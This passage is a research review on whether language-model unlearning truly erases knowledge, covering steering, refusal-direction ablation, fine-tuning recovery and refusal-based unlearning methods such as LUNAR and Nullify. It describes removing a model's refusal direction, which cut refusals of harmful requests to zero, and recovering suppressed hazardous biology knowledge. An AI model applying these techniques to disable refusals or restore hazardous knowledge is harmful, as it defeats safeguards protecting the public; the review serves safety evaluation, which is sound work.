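The method failed on TOFU. In a version of Phi-1.5 that had unlearned two authors, steering made the correct answer rarer or left its frequency unchanged on almost all of the 40 questions. It also failed on facts that Seyitoğlu and colleagues had overwritten with ROME, a method that edits single facts. Steering weakened the false replacement but did not bring back the true answer. They suggest that Harry Potter answers are easier to restore because the model has many connections between the characters, places and events, whereas a TOFU author's birthplace may depend on a single training sentence.

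But Xiang and colleagues did recover TOFU facts, though in larger models, so the narrowness of the subject cannot be the only obstacle. Another may be what s contains. Eldan and Russinovich's method trains a model to answer questions about Harry Potter as if they were about unfamiliar names, and adding the difference between the two kinds of question nearly reverses that. A TOFU model may instead have learned to produce a suppression shift when a question contains a forgotten author's name. Questions with other names would not trigger the shift, so s would include it, and adding s would strengthen the suppression. Xiang and colleagues instead subtract the shift. Repeating the TOFU experiment with a negative multiple of s would test this explanation.

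### The activation-fragmentation study

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, use the same differences between named and anonymized questions to measure knowledge without generating any text. They argue that the differences for many questions about a subject should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it does not. They call this scatter activation fragmentation. One of their measures divides the questions into ten batches, finds the average direction of each batch, and takes the mean squared distance between these directions, on a scale from 0 to 2. In all ten chat models they tested, the scatter was lower for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for TOFU.

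This comparison may not isolate knowledge. The Harry Potter questions repeatedly involve the same characters, while the TOFU questions concern many unrelated authors. Swapping the same few names would produce similar differences even in a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter. Questions about an invented series with recurring characters would make a fairer comparison.

They also tested whether steering recovers knowledge from three chat models that had unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. As in Seyitoğlu and colleagues' method, they used the unlearned model to compute a separate vector for each question. For each of 25 questions, they drew 500 replies with steering and 500 without, and recorded how often the most common word from the true answer appeared. Their AUC is the probability that a steered question gets a higher frequency than an unsteered one, so 0.5 means steering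 makes no difference. The AUC measures whether answer words become more common, which is a weaker result than a correct answer. Because each vector belongs to one question, the test cannot reveal a suppression direction shared by many questions.

Across the nine combinations of model and subject, the AUC averaged 0.71 after DPO, 0.78 after NPO and 0.45 after gradient ascent, the same as for models that had not unlearned anything. These results agree with Xiang and colleagues about DPO and NPO and contradict them about gradient ascent, though both the agreement and the contradiction are weaker than they first appear.

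The NPO models had hardly forgotten anything. Only two of the nine passed Peleg and colleagues' check, which requires a word overlap with the forgotten text below 0.10 and little loss on the retain set. Both had been trained to forget Shakespeare, where the untouched models were already below 0.10, and in both the overlap was slightly higher after NPO than before. The overlap rose in seven of the nine NPO runs. This may be because the printed formula for the loss has (p/q)^(−β) where Zhang and colleagues have (p/q)^β, and minimizing it would make the answers meant to be forgotten more probable. The minus sign could be a misprint, but the results are consistent with the formula as printed.

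After gradient ascent, eight of the nine runs had an AUC of exactly 0.5 because the answer-word frequency was zero both with and without steering (the average under steering was 0.000). Even a model without the knowledge should sometimes produce an answer word by chance in hundreds of varied replies, so damage to the model is a plausible cause. These runs had no retain term, whereas Xiang and colleagues used one with gradient ascent.

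DPO lowered the overlap in seven of nine runs. The preferred replies were answers from the retain set, so the training contained no "I don't know" replies. An AUC of 0.71 would then suggest that steering can recover suppressed knowledge even when DPO has not taught the model to abstain.

However, one of the RMU runs casts doubt on the test. After RMU training on Harry Potter, Llama-2-7B had the same overlap with the forgotten text as the untouched model (0.131) and nearly the same frequency of answer words under steering (0.264 against 0.265). Yet its AUC was 0.710, compared with 0.428 for the untouched model. If two models that behave so similarly can differ this much in AUC, an AUC of 0.71 after DPO is little evidence that steering recovered anything.

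## The direct test: removing the model's own refusal direction

Łucki et al. and Xiang et al. computed their directions from the forgotten questions or similar ones, so their experiments show that a shift hides knowledge, but not whether the same shift causes safety refusals. In 2026, a researcher tested this directly in a short project for a course on technical AI safety. The researcher used harmful requests to find the refusal direction, then removed it from a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, but the biology answers did not come back. The write-up is informal and not peer-reviewed, and only one of the six models allowed a proper test.

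### Six unlearned versions of Llama-3

The project used six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned the WMDP biology material. Before unlearning, this chat model scored 73.2% on the biology questions and refused 98% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. The RMU version came from the company Scale AI and the other five from OPTML, a university research group. Each used a different method. Three were the familiar RMU, gradient difference and NPO, and the other three were:

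- ILU-RMU is RMU with an added penalty, meant to stop the forgotten material from returning when somebody later fine-tunes the model on another task.
- NPO-ILU adds the same penalty to NPO.
- IDK-AP fine-tunes the model to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions. The letters AP stand for answer preservation, a term in the loss that keeps the model answering retain-set questions.

### No recovery in the ILU-RMU model

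The researcher looked for a refusal direction in each unlearned model and used held-out AdvBench requests to check that it controlled refusal. Without this check, a failure to restore biology answers by removing the direction would be uninformative, because the direction might have nothing to do with refusal.

Only the ILU-RMU model passed. Removing its refusal direction cut refusals from 98% to 0%, but biology accuracy did not recover. The 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Unlearning had lowered this model's biology accuracy by about 39 points, so the refusal direction could account for at most 4% of that drop. Removing random directions, or a control direction built by the same procedure, made no difference to accuracy either.

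The RMU loss gives a reason to expect this result. It pushes activations along a random vector, whose cosine with the refusal direction would typically be about 0.016. Removing the refusal direction would then remove only about 0.03% of the push's squared length. (The entries of RMU's vector are all positive, so the overlap would be larger if the refusal direction's entries mostly had one sign.)

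The experiment does rule out a less direct route, in which the push leads the chat model's later layers to write the refusal direction and this lowers the biology score. In that case, removing the direction should have raised the score, but it did not. The behaviour of another RMU model also fits this null result. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, the RMU model declined only 1.4% of WMDP biology questions asked without answer options, compared with 1.9% for the original model.

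The test is limited because refusal may have been inactive on the questions the project used to measure recovery, given what Epifantsev and colleagues found about answer options. The null result still means that something other than refusal lowered the ILU-RMU model's multiple-choice score, but it doesn't show whether refusal also blocks biology answers in ordinary conversation.

### Why the other five models gave no result

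Removing the best candidate direction only partly reduced the RMU model's refusals. The gradient-difference model refused less often after ablation, but its text was too incoherent for the change to mean much, and its MMLU score of 24.9% was no better than guessing. The two NPO models wrote such incoherent text that the researcher could not measure refusal. The IDK-AP model did not refuse harmful requests even before ablation, so ablation could not reduce its refusals.

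The NPO models still scored about 55% on MMLU, even though the text they generated was incoherent. *Unlearners Can Lie* offers an explanation. After NPO, a model's first-token probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, which are often rare or irrelevant. These tokens ruin free text, but multiple-choice scoring compares only the answer letters, whose relative ranking can survive NPO.

The same study found that NPO models seem to abstain because they avoid the first four answer letters. When it added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the models chose it often, but they chose a sentence about Californian weather in the same position about as often. When it shuffled the position of the added option, the models picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing.

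The project could have avoided some of these obstacles by taking the refusal direction from the original Llama, since this doesn't require the unlearned model to refuse anything. The IDK-AP model would have been the most interesting case, because it was trained on examples of declining to answer. Refusal was an unlikely explanation for RMU-type models from the start, because their loss pushes activations in a random direction. The one clean result comes from such a model, so it can't be extended to DPO with refusal targets.

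### More than one refusal direction

Removing one direction would be an incomplete test if refusal involves several. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, including Llama-3-8B. They started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, instead of taking a difference in means. The loss was lower when removing the vector made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left replies to harmless requests unchanged.

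They then extended the search to cones. A cone here is the set of all directions made by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular vectors:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative multiple of a refusal direction would work against refusal. To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from it and removed each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

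Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. In Gemma-2-2B, removing one refusal direction from the activations also weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction must leave the cosine between the other direction and the activations unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that nearly satisfy it. Removing more of these together made Gemma-2-2B comply more often, and removing four or more worked better than removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

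The ILU-RMU model could thus contain other refusal directions that the project left in place. These cannot have been enough to produce refusals on their own, since the model refused none of the test requests after ablation. The refusal hypothesis could still hold if they block biology answers but are too weak to block a harmful request. This is possible because two mechanisms can share some directions without sharing the main one. Removing a whole cone of refusal directions from the ILU-RMU model would settle whether the remaining directions block biology answers.

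Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized all their directions towards the same target replies, so some may be different ways of producing the same output. Still, a study that compares unlearning with refusal should use more than one refusal direction, especially if it finds no recovery.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

Safety refusal requires a model both to recognize that a request is harmful and to decline it. Unlearning might share only the recognition with safety refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that harmfulness and refusal are different signals in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B chat models.

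They compared activations at two places in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the chat template that follows it. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they used harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for the accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but those for accepted requests at the end of the template. Activations for the refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second. The activations therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the template.

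Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position and tested the resulting harmfulness and refusal directions by steering. Adding either one could make Llama-3 refuse harmless instructions. To distinguish their effects, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes. Steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed its answers about harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction seems to promote refusal without changing how the model classifies the request.

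On Llama-2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1, so removing one would directly remove about 1% of the other's squared length. If the ILU-RMU model is similar in this respect, removing its refusal direction left the harmfulness signal nearly intact, and that signal could still help trigger RMU's push. The Gemma-2-2B experiment suggests instead that a prompt's subject triggers the push. However, Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions differ more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, so a harmfulness signal for biological weapons might be hard to distinguish from a signal for the subject.

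Comparing the suppression direction with both safety directions would help, but neither Łucki and colleagues nor the six-model project reports a cosine similarity between a suppression direction and the safety-refusal direction. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* reports a cosine of 0.988, but between the shift on forgotten questions and the edit made by the unlearning method, not safety refusal. For scale, Zhao and colleagues found that activations for refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, while those for accepted requests averaged −0.14.

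### Removing the difference between the models

The researcher next tried the method of the July 2024 note on Zephyr-7B, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which removes the difference in mean activations between the original and the unlearned model. This direction comes from biology questions, so it should capture whatever unlearning changed, with or without refusal. It raised biology accuracy in four of the six models, listed here from the largest recovery to the smallest (in percent, with gains in percentage points):

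| | Share of gap recovered | Gain | Accuracy before ablation | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64 | 29.8 | 26.6 | 56.4 |
| ILU-RMU | 61 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 57.9 |
| RMU | 57 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 53.9 |
| IDK-AP | 19 | 7.2 | 34.9 | 42.1 |

In the ILU-RMU model, removing the suppression direction restored almost 24 points of accuracy, whereas removing the refusal direction could have restored at most 1.4. These results are the project's best evidence that refusal and suppression are separate in models of this type, because both come from the same model and the same questions. MMLU scores stayed about the same after ablation, and the control directions restored no significant accuracy, so the recovery cannot be a general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions.

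The NPO figure is harder to interpret. It is higher than the 45% that Łucki and colleagues recovered from their NPO model, but this model wrote incoherent text whatever the input. Ablation changed how it ranked the answer letters but did not restore its ability to explain an answer.

The researcher tried 16 combinations of layer and averaging method for NPO, IDK-AP and the two models without a confirmed recovery (gradient difference and NPO-ILU). Choosing the best of 16 exaggerates the gain. If none of the combinations had any effect, a sampling error of about 1.3 points would still make the best one appear to gain roughly 2 points. IDK-AP's gain of 7 points is therefore probably partly real, and NPO's gain of 30 is far larger than selection could produce.

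### Fine-tuning on arithmetic

Łucki and colleagues had restored knowledge by fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples, but some of their examples still concerned general biology. The researcher chose data further from the subject, the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. Such problems contain no biology, so any biology answers that return must already have been in the model, apart from lucky guesses. These are the accuracies before and after fine-tuning, in percent:

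| | Biology before | Biology after | Gap recovered | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 59 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 14 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Arithmetic training recovered 92% of the RMU gap, while ablation recovered 57%. Much of what ablation failed to restore was therefore still in the model, which supports treating an ablation result as a minimum estimate of what remains. The extra penalty in the ILU models seems to have worked to some extent, since both models recovered less than their counterparts without it.

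The researcher discounts the gradient-difference result because MMLU also rose by 30 points, which suggests a general improvement, and fairly objects to calling the biology recovery specific. But arithmetic problems can't teach a model law, history and virology, so much of the model's general knowledge must have survived unlearning, even though its MMLU score had fallen to the level of guessing. Gradient difference had blocked access to far more than the forget set, which makes the model poorly suited to testing for a selective mechanism such as refusal.

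Fine-tuning cannot show what was blocking the answers, because it changes weights throughout the model and could undo a random push, a learned abstention or a refusal. The arithmetic results therefore support only the claim that the knowledge remained.

### Reading the answers

The researcher also had the RMU and ILU-RMU models write out their reasoning, and graded a sample of answers that had changed after the intervention. An answer counted as genuine if the text supported the correct option. Other answers had the right letter but text that did not support it, or text that was incoherent or contradicted the letter. For comparison, the researcher graded answers that had been correct both before and after (all figures in percent):

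| | Genuine | Right letter without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40 | 23 | 37 |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63 | 0 | 37 |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60 | 10 | 30 |

In the original Llama, only about 7% of answers were contradictory. Much of the contradiction in the unlearned models therefore comes from lasting damage, since it also affects answers that the models never lost. The write-up describes the samples as small, and every percentage is consistent with a sample of 30 answers, which would give a sampling error of about 9 points. With samples of that size, the difference between 47% and 60% for ILU-RMU could easily be chance.

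Counting only genuine answers would reduce the recovery considerably. For ILU-RMU, it would fall from 23.6 points to about 11, or 47% of the original figure. This count is stricter than the usual measure, since the original model's 73.2% also includes lucky guesses. But 11 points is still several times the 1.4 points that removing the refusal direction could have restored, so the comparison between the two directions still holds.

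Multiple-choice scores can miss losses of knowledge as well as exaggerate recoveries. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* used generated questions to search for failures both near the forgotten subject and further from it, and found that unlearned models had lost harmless knowledge without a severe drop on standard benchmarks. Studies of recovery could use the same questions to test whether ablation also restores this knowledge.

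### The model trained to say "I don't know"

After being trained to decline biology questions, the IDK-AP model refused 0% of the harmful AdvBench requests and complied with most of them. The original Llama refused 98%.

Refusals of harmful requests disappeared when the model learned to abstain, which suggests that the two kinds of declining are separate. If abstention worked by strengthening the mechanism for safety refusal, those refusals should have stayed common or spread. The training was also an accidental version of the ablation experiment. Biology accuracy was still only 35% without the refusals, so the missing answers did not depend on a working refusal of harmful requests.

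This argument does not rule out that harmful requests no longer activate the old refusal direction while biology questions still do. Removing the original Llama's refusal direction from the IDK-AP model would test this. The write-up also does not report how often the model says "I don't know" to biology questions, so the contrast between abstaining and refusing is partly inferred from how the model was trained.

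General damage to the IDK-AP model is another complication. The model scored 47.3% on MMLU. If the original scored about 65%, close to the ILU-RMU model's score, the IDK-AP model kept about 55% of the original's MMLU points above guessing. Had it kept the same share in biology, it would have scored about 52%, so general damage could explain roughly 21 of the 38 points it lost there. If much of the loss was damage, the model's small recovery under both ablation and fine-tuning is less surprising.

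The checkpoint may not be typical of its method either. *Unlearners Can Lie* reports that IDK-AP models often said "I don't know" to biology questions but kept a high multiple-choice score, which it calls masked knowledge. Their abstention, like safety refusal, affected what they said but not which letter they chose. Such a model would suit the comparison with refusal better than a damaged one, provided the researcher measures recovery in open-ended answers.

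### How narrow training changes refusal elsewhere

Training easily disturbs refusal, which might be a more ordinary explanation for the IDK-AP model's loss of safety refusals. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used NPO to unlearn refusals instead of knowledge. They used a model's refusals in one domain as the forget set, then measured refusals in that domain and six others, in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

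Unlearning refusals of cybersecurity requests reduced them from 67% to 6% in Mistral and from 93% to 10% in Qwen. It also reduced refusals of general safety requests, from 94% to 64% in Mistral but only from 98% to 91% in Qwen. The effects spread more widely when the target was general safety. Refusal rates before and after this training, in percent, were:

| Domain | Mistral before | Mistral after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
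|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 98.0 | 18.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 93.0 | 13.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 71.0 |
| Medical and legal advice | 45.8 | 16.7 | 41.7 | 33.3 |

MMLU fell by about one point in Mistral and hardly at all in Qwen, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues stopped training before general ability suffered. General damage therefore doesn't explain the lost refusals. Adding refusals from the other domains to the retain set only partly restored them. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals returned to 69.5%, slightly above their original level, but bias refusals reached only 56.5%.

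Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models as they were before this training. At an early layer, they computed a main direction for the target domain and measured its cosine similarity with activations from the other domains. In Mistral, the safety direction overlapped with all the other domains, while the cybersecurity direction was closest to safety requests. These overlaps match the domains where refusals decreased, but two interventions are too few to establish that overlap predicts the decrease.

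Mushtaq and colleagues trained directly against refusals, whereas IDK-AP did not, so the two cases are not equivalent. Training on arithmetic or on retain-set answers may erode refusal in yet another way. Still, their results make it plausible that a change aimed at one domain removed refusals in others. The IDK-AP result then shows that learned abstention can exist without safety refusal, but it does not rule out that the two sometimes share parts.

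Unlearning doesn't always weaken refusal. The RMU model refused less often than the original Llama, but the ILU-RMU model still refused 98% of AdvBench requests before ablation. Developers who use unlearning as an extra safeguard should measure refusals on subjects outside the forget set, because a model might lose some hazardous biology knowledge but refuse fewer requests about other hazards.

The spread between domains also suggests another test of the refusal hypothesis. One could take a model that has already unlearned biology and make it unlearn refusals of cybersecurity requests, using training data that contain no biology. If the model still knows the biology but refuses to answer, some of its biology answers should return as it loses those refusals.

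### Declining because a name is unfamiliar

Even if abstention is separate from safety refusal, unlearning might use the mechanism by which a model declines questions about things it doesn't know. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, call this knowledge refusal to distinguish it from safety refusal. They studied it in the 2B and 9B Gemma 2 models and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B.

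*Do I Know This Entity?* tested each model on the names of players, films, cities and songs. It counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong. It then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to only one of the two groups. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four types of name and occurred in the middle layers. They came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before Gemma was trained to decline questions about unknown names.

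The features also affected the chat model's behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name direction, the smaller Gemma declined almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. When they edited the model so that it could no longer write this direction, it declined far fewer questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The steering was strong, at about twice the length of the activations, but they also added random features at the same strength as a control. Effects in the larger Gemma and in Llama were similar but weaker.

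Attention heads in later layers normally collect facts about a name and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model uses them to answer. The unknown-name direction reduces these heads' attention to the name, so a model could fail a multiple-choice question because it never retrieved the fact. Safety refusal, by contrast, seems to leave the choice of letter almost unchanged.

If DPO on "I don't know" replies teaches a model to treat TOFU's forgotten authors as unknown, the model could answer fewer questions about them in conversation, and the probabilities that TOFU compares could also fall. This explanation fits WMDP less naturally, since many of its questions are about procedures and properties rather than a single name.

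Removing the unknown-name feature's direction from both the unlearned model and TOFU's never-trained model should show whether unlearning only suppressed the facts about TOFU's authors. If it did, the unlearned model should then give the correct biographies, while the never-trained model should make them up. Finding the feature active after unlearning would not be enough to show suppression, because it should also be active in the never-trained model, which has no facts about these authors to suppress.

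## Unlearning built on refusal by design

Some unlearning methods are designed to make a model decline to answer. They push forget-set activations towards the activations the model has when it refuses a request or says it doesn't know something. If the resulting models pass unlearning tests, that shows such a push is sufficient, but not that NPO or gradient ascent works this way, because pushes in other directions may pass the same tests.

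### How LUNAR redirects activations

In *LUNAR* (2025), Shen, Qiu and colleagues start from two sets of prompts that a chat model already declines. The first contains harmful requests from Arditi and colleagues' data, which trigger safety refusal. The second contains 200 questions about imaginary countries, creatures and laws, which trigger abstention.

The method, also called LUNAR, works on the output of one MLP layer. Let o be that output for a given token in the original model. The push is a difference in means:

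v = (average of o over the declined prompts) − (average of o over the forget set)

Training then changes the output from o to o', with one loss for each set:

L_forget = average of ||o' − (o + v)||

L_retain = average of ||o' − o||

The forget loss trains the model to add v to the activation at every token of a forget-set prompt, and the retain loss trains it to leave all other activations unchanged. RMU's target is instead a random vector that replaces the activation.

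LUNAR trains only the last matrix of the MLP, W, which turns the neuron activations h into the output, o = hW. If training changes W by D, the output changes by hD. The losses are lowest when hD equals v on forget-set tokens and zero on retain-set tokens. A matrix of the form D = wvᵀ can achieve this, because

hD = (h·w)v

and it is enough to find a vector w for which h·w is 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on the others. So w is a detector for the forget set, and v is what the layer adds when the detector responds. Shen and colleagues show that the squared version of their loss is a linear regression with an exact solution. Apart from a small stabilizing term, the change in that solution has this form. LUNAR is therefore a gate in the sense used earlier. In practice they train by gradient descent, which may only approximate the exact solution.

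To choose the layer, Shen and colleagues apply the push at different layers and compare the model's replies with example sentences. They look for replies close in meaning to "I apologize that I don't have access to this information" and far from any mention of danger or ethics. At the chosen layer, a vector made from harmful requests leads the model to say that it cannot determine the date of a contract, without calling the question harmful. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent refusal separately from harmfulness.

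### What LUNAR achieves

The main test uses PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about 20 invented contracts between invented companies. Shen and colleagues measured ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the words in the true answer that appear in the reply, and combined the results for the two sets:

deviation score = 100 × √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

A score of 0 means that no words of the forgotten answers and all words of the retained ones appear. The scores were:

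| | Llama2-7B | Gemma-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 39.8 | 26.6 | 30.7 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 22.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| LUNAR | 7.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 34.1 | 26.1 | 33.0 |

LUNAR does much better on word overlap than the never-trained model, which ought to be the ideal. As Yoon and colleagues warned, a model that always declines gets a lower overlap score than one that sometimes guesses right, so a low score does not mean that the model behaves as if it had never seen the contract.

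Shen and colleagues also made the models unlearn common facts from their original training, such as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*. Vectors from harmful requests and vectors from questions about imaginary things both reduced recall of the forgotten facts to zero in all three models, and retain-set recall differed by at most 0.005 between the two. For facts taught by fine-tuning, the vectors from harmful requests worked better, because fine-tuning had weakened the models' ability to say that they don't know.

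Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. Forget quality is TOFU's measure of whether the unlearned model ranks right and wrong answers like a model never trained on the data to be forgotten. It is a p-value, so a value near 1 means that the test finds no difference, and values below 0.05 usually count as failure. In *Nullify* (2026), Zhai, Liu and colleagues measured LUNAR's forget quality on Llama-2-7B as 0.87 when the model had to forget 5% of TOFU and 0.47 when it had to forget 10%. LUNAR passed both times, but word overlap on the retained authors dropped from 0.98 to 0.69 and 0.53 respectively. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, LUNAR had little effect: the model's score on the articles it should have forgotten fell from 0.63 to 0.55, compared with 0.33 for a retrained model.

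*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a forget quality of only 0.08 for LUNAR on PISTOL with Llama2-7B, although Shen also co-wrote LUNAR. On 5% of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, LUNAR averaged 0.54 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41. This variability makes it hard to rank LUNAR against other methods.

Kim and colleagues blame the use of one fixed layer for every question. They copied hidden states from a model that knew the forget-set answers into one never trained on them, which raised its accuracy on the answer tokens from 61% to 100%. Success at some layer is unsurprising, since the last hidden state almost determines the output. It is more informative that the earliest layer from which copying kept working varied widely between tokens. A push at a single layer may therefore come too early for some answers and too late for others.

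### Subtracting the push again

If LUNAR adds v, subtracting v should bring the answers back. Shen and colleagues tried this on PISTOL, using a version of LUNAR that modifies several layers (three in Llama2-7B). They subtracted each layer's own vector from its output. The answers did not come back in Llama2-7B or Gemma-7B, where ROUGE-1 recall on the forget set was 0.000. In Qwen2-7B, recall rose from 0.012 to 0.160.

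They suggest that refusal occupies a broad region of activation space, whereas recalling a fact requires an activation in a small one. Training never reduces the loss to zero, so forget-set activations end up somewhere in the broad region but not exactly v away from where they started. Subtracting v therefore doesn't return them to the small region, and the model answers incorrectly.

This explanation predicts near misses, such as a wrong date where the question asks for a date. The never-trained models show how much recall guessing produces. Their deviation scores imply a forget-set recall of at most 0.34, 0.26 and 0.33 in the three models, and probably not much less, since they should recall the retained contracts well. Llama and Gemma's recall of exactly 0.000 is far below that, so they were apparently not guessing. They may still have been declining to answer, or the subtraction may have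 broken their output.

The detector suggests why subtraction could break the output. In a transformer, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. One PISTOL question asks for the effective date of the contract between two named companies. If a question about a retained contract has the same wording, all the tokens before the first company name have identical activations in both questions. The trained layer therefore can't add v to these tokens in one question but not the other. With 19 retained contracts and one to forget, it probably adds very little there. Subtracting the full v from those tokens would then push them far in the opposite direction, to values that the later layers have never processed.

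Directional ablation would avoid this problem because the amount it removes depends on the activation. It would also act at every layer, whereas Shen and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount at a few layers. They don't report trying different strengths, which Xiang and colleagues had to do to restore TOFU answers by steering. Ablation stopped refusals in the Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen models that Arditi and colleagues tested, so applying it to LUNAR's models would be a much better test of whether the refusal push alone hides the answers.

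The later studies don't fill this gap. Zhai and colleagues did not try to recover answers from LUNAR, and the attacks Kim and colleagues describe are paraphrased questions and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits.

Shen and colleagues also tried skipping the modified layers. Recall rose to between 0.115 and 0.150, mostly through single-word matches and lucky guesses between two options. Skipping the layers removes the push, but it also removes everything else they normally contribute.

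The failed recoveries are poor evidence that LUNAR erased the knowledge. LUNAR leaves the weights of every other layer unchanged, and if training stays near the exact solution, each edited matrix is the old one plus a single detector and vector, so most of the knowledge must still be in the model. This is a reason to interpret the ablation studies cautiously, because an intervention can fail to restore answers even when the unlearning method has barely changed the stored facts.

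### Replacing one concept with another

Unlearning can also replace an answer with something other than a refusal. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), Ye, Zhang and Wu made models mistake one person for another. To make Llama-3-8B forget Stephen King, they ran five sentences containing his name and averaged the neuron activations at the end of the name in one MLP layer. They also averaged the layer's hidden states at that position, once with King's name and once with Donald Trump's. They then edited the MLP's last matrix so that King's pattern of neuron activations makes the layer add the difference between the two hidden-state averages.

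The edit is again a detector multiplied by a fixed vector. To protect other knowledge, Ye and colleagues restrict the detector to directions that the model hardly uses when processing 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The edit takes about 21 seconds and needs no training. Asked where King's family settled when he was eleven, the edited model answered Queens, New York, and said that King was later known as Donald Trump.

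Ye and colleagues tested the method on 200 well-known people. The average probability of the correct answer was, in percent:

| Llama-3-8B | Forgotten people, direct questions | Forgotten people, multiple choice | Other people, direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.1 | 71.5 | 58.9 |
| Fine-tuned to refuse | 19.3 | 67.4 | 30.5 |
| DPO with refusals | 23.5 | 68.3 | 39.4 |
| Redirected to another concept | 13.1 | 54.0 | 56.8 |

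Training on refusals barely changed the multiple-choice results, as one would expect if refusal doesn't affect which letter the model picks. It also reduced correct answers about people the model should have remembered. Concept redirection lowered the multiple-choice results more and did less damage to answers about those people. But the model still gave the correct option a probability of 54%, so much of the knowledge was still in use.

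They then varied the target. Redirecting to famous people worked better than to obscure ones, and redirecting to the computer game Minecraft also worked well. With Minecraft as the target, the model sometimes gave answers that fitted neither the author King nor the game, such as that he was a physicist. They also tried two targets that did not represent a person or a game: Gaussian noise scaled to the length of the original hidden state, and a vector optimized to make the model decline questions about the forgotten person.

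All of these targets suppressed the answers with little effect on other knowledge. The rejection vector did best on direct questions, but its effect varied more between question formats. Noise was slightly weaker than the other two, and redirection to another concept was the most consistent. Ye and colleagues suspect that noise only blocks recall, whereas the other targets also give the model something else to say. Famous targets worked better, which supports this, since the model knows more about them.

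Ye and colleagues optimized the rejection vector for the output it produces, so it may not match the direction behind safety refusal. Their comparison is therefore about declining to answer in general.

### Steering towards "I don't know"

Zhai and colleagues' own method, Nullify, changes no weights. For each forget-set question, they run the model once with the true answer appended and once with an "I don't know" reply appended. The difference between the two average activations is a vector r that points from abstaining towards answering. While the model reads a question, Nullify adds αMx to the activations in ten layers. Here x is the activation at the question's last token, α is −2, and M is a matrix meant to turn x into r for forget-set questions and into zero for all others.

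Zhai and colleagues solve for M directly. They first restrict it to directions that are nearly unused by questions the model should still answer, then fit it to the forget set. Since every forget-set question has the same target, the solution reduces to

Mx = (s·x)r

for some vector s. Different questions therefore get different amounts of the same push, and s is a detector like the one in LUNAR.

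On 5% of TOFU, Nullify achieved a forget quality of 0.96 and kept general ability at the original model's 0.62. When asked about a forgotten author, the steered model replied that the information was not provided. Setting α to zero would immediately bring back every answer, because the weights are untouched. TOFU's main test can thus pass a model that still has all the knowledge it was supposed to lose. A simpler measure did show a difference, as 25.3% of the steered model's replies to plain questions still contained the true answer, compared with 8.5% for the never-trained model and 97.5% before steering.

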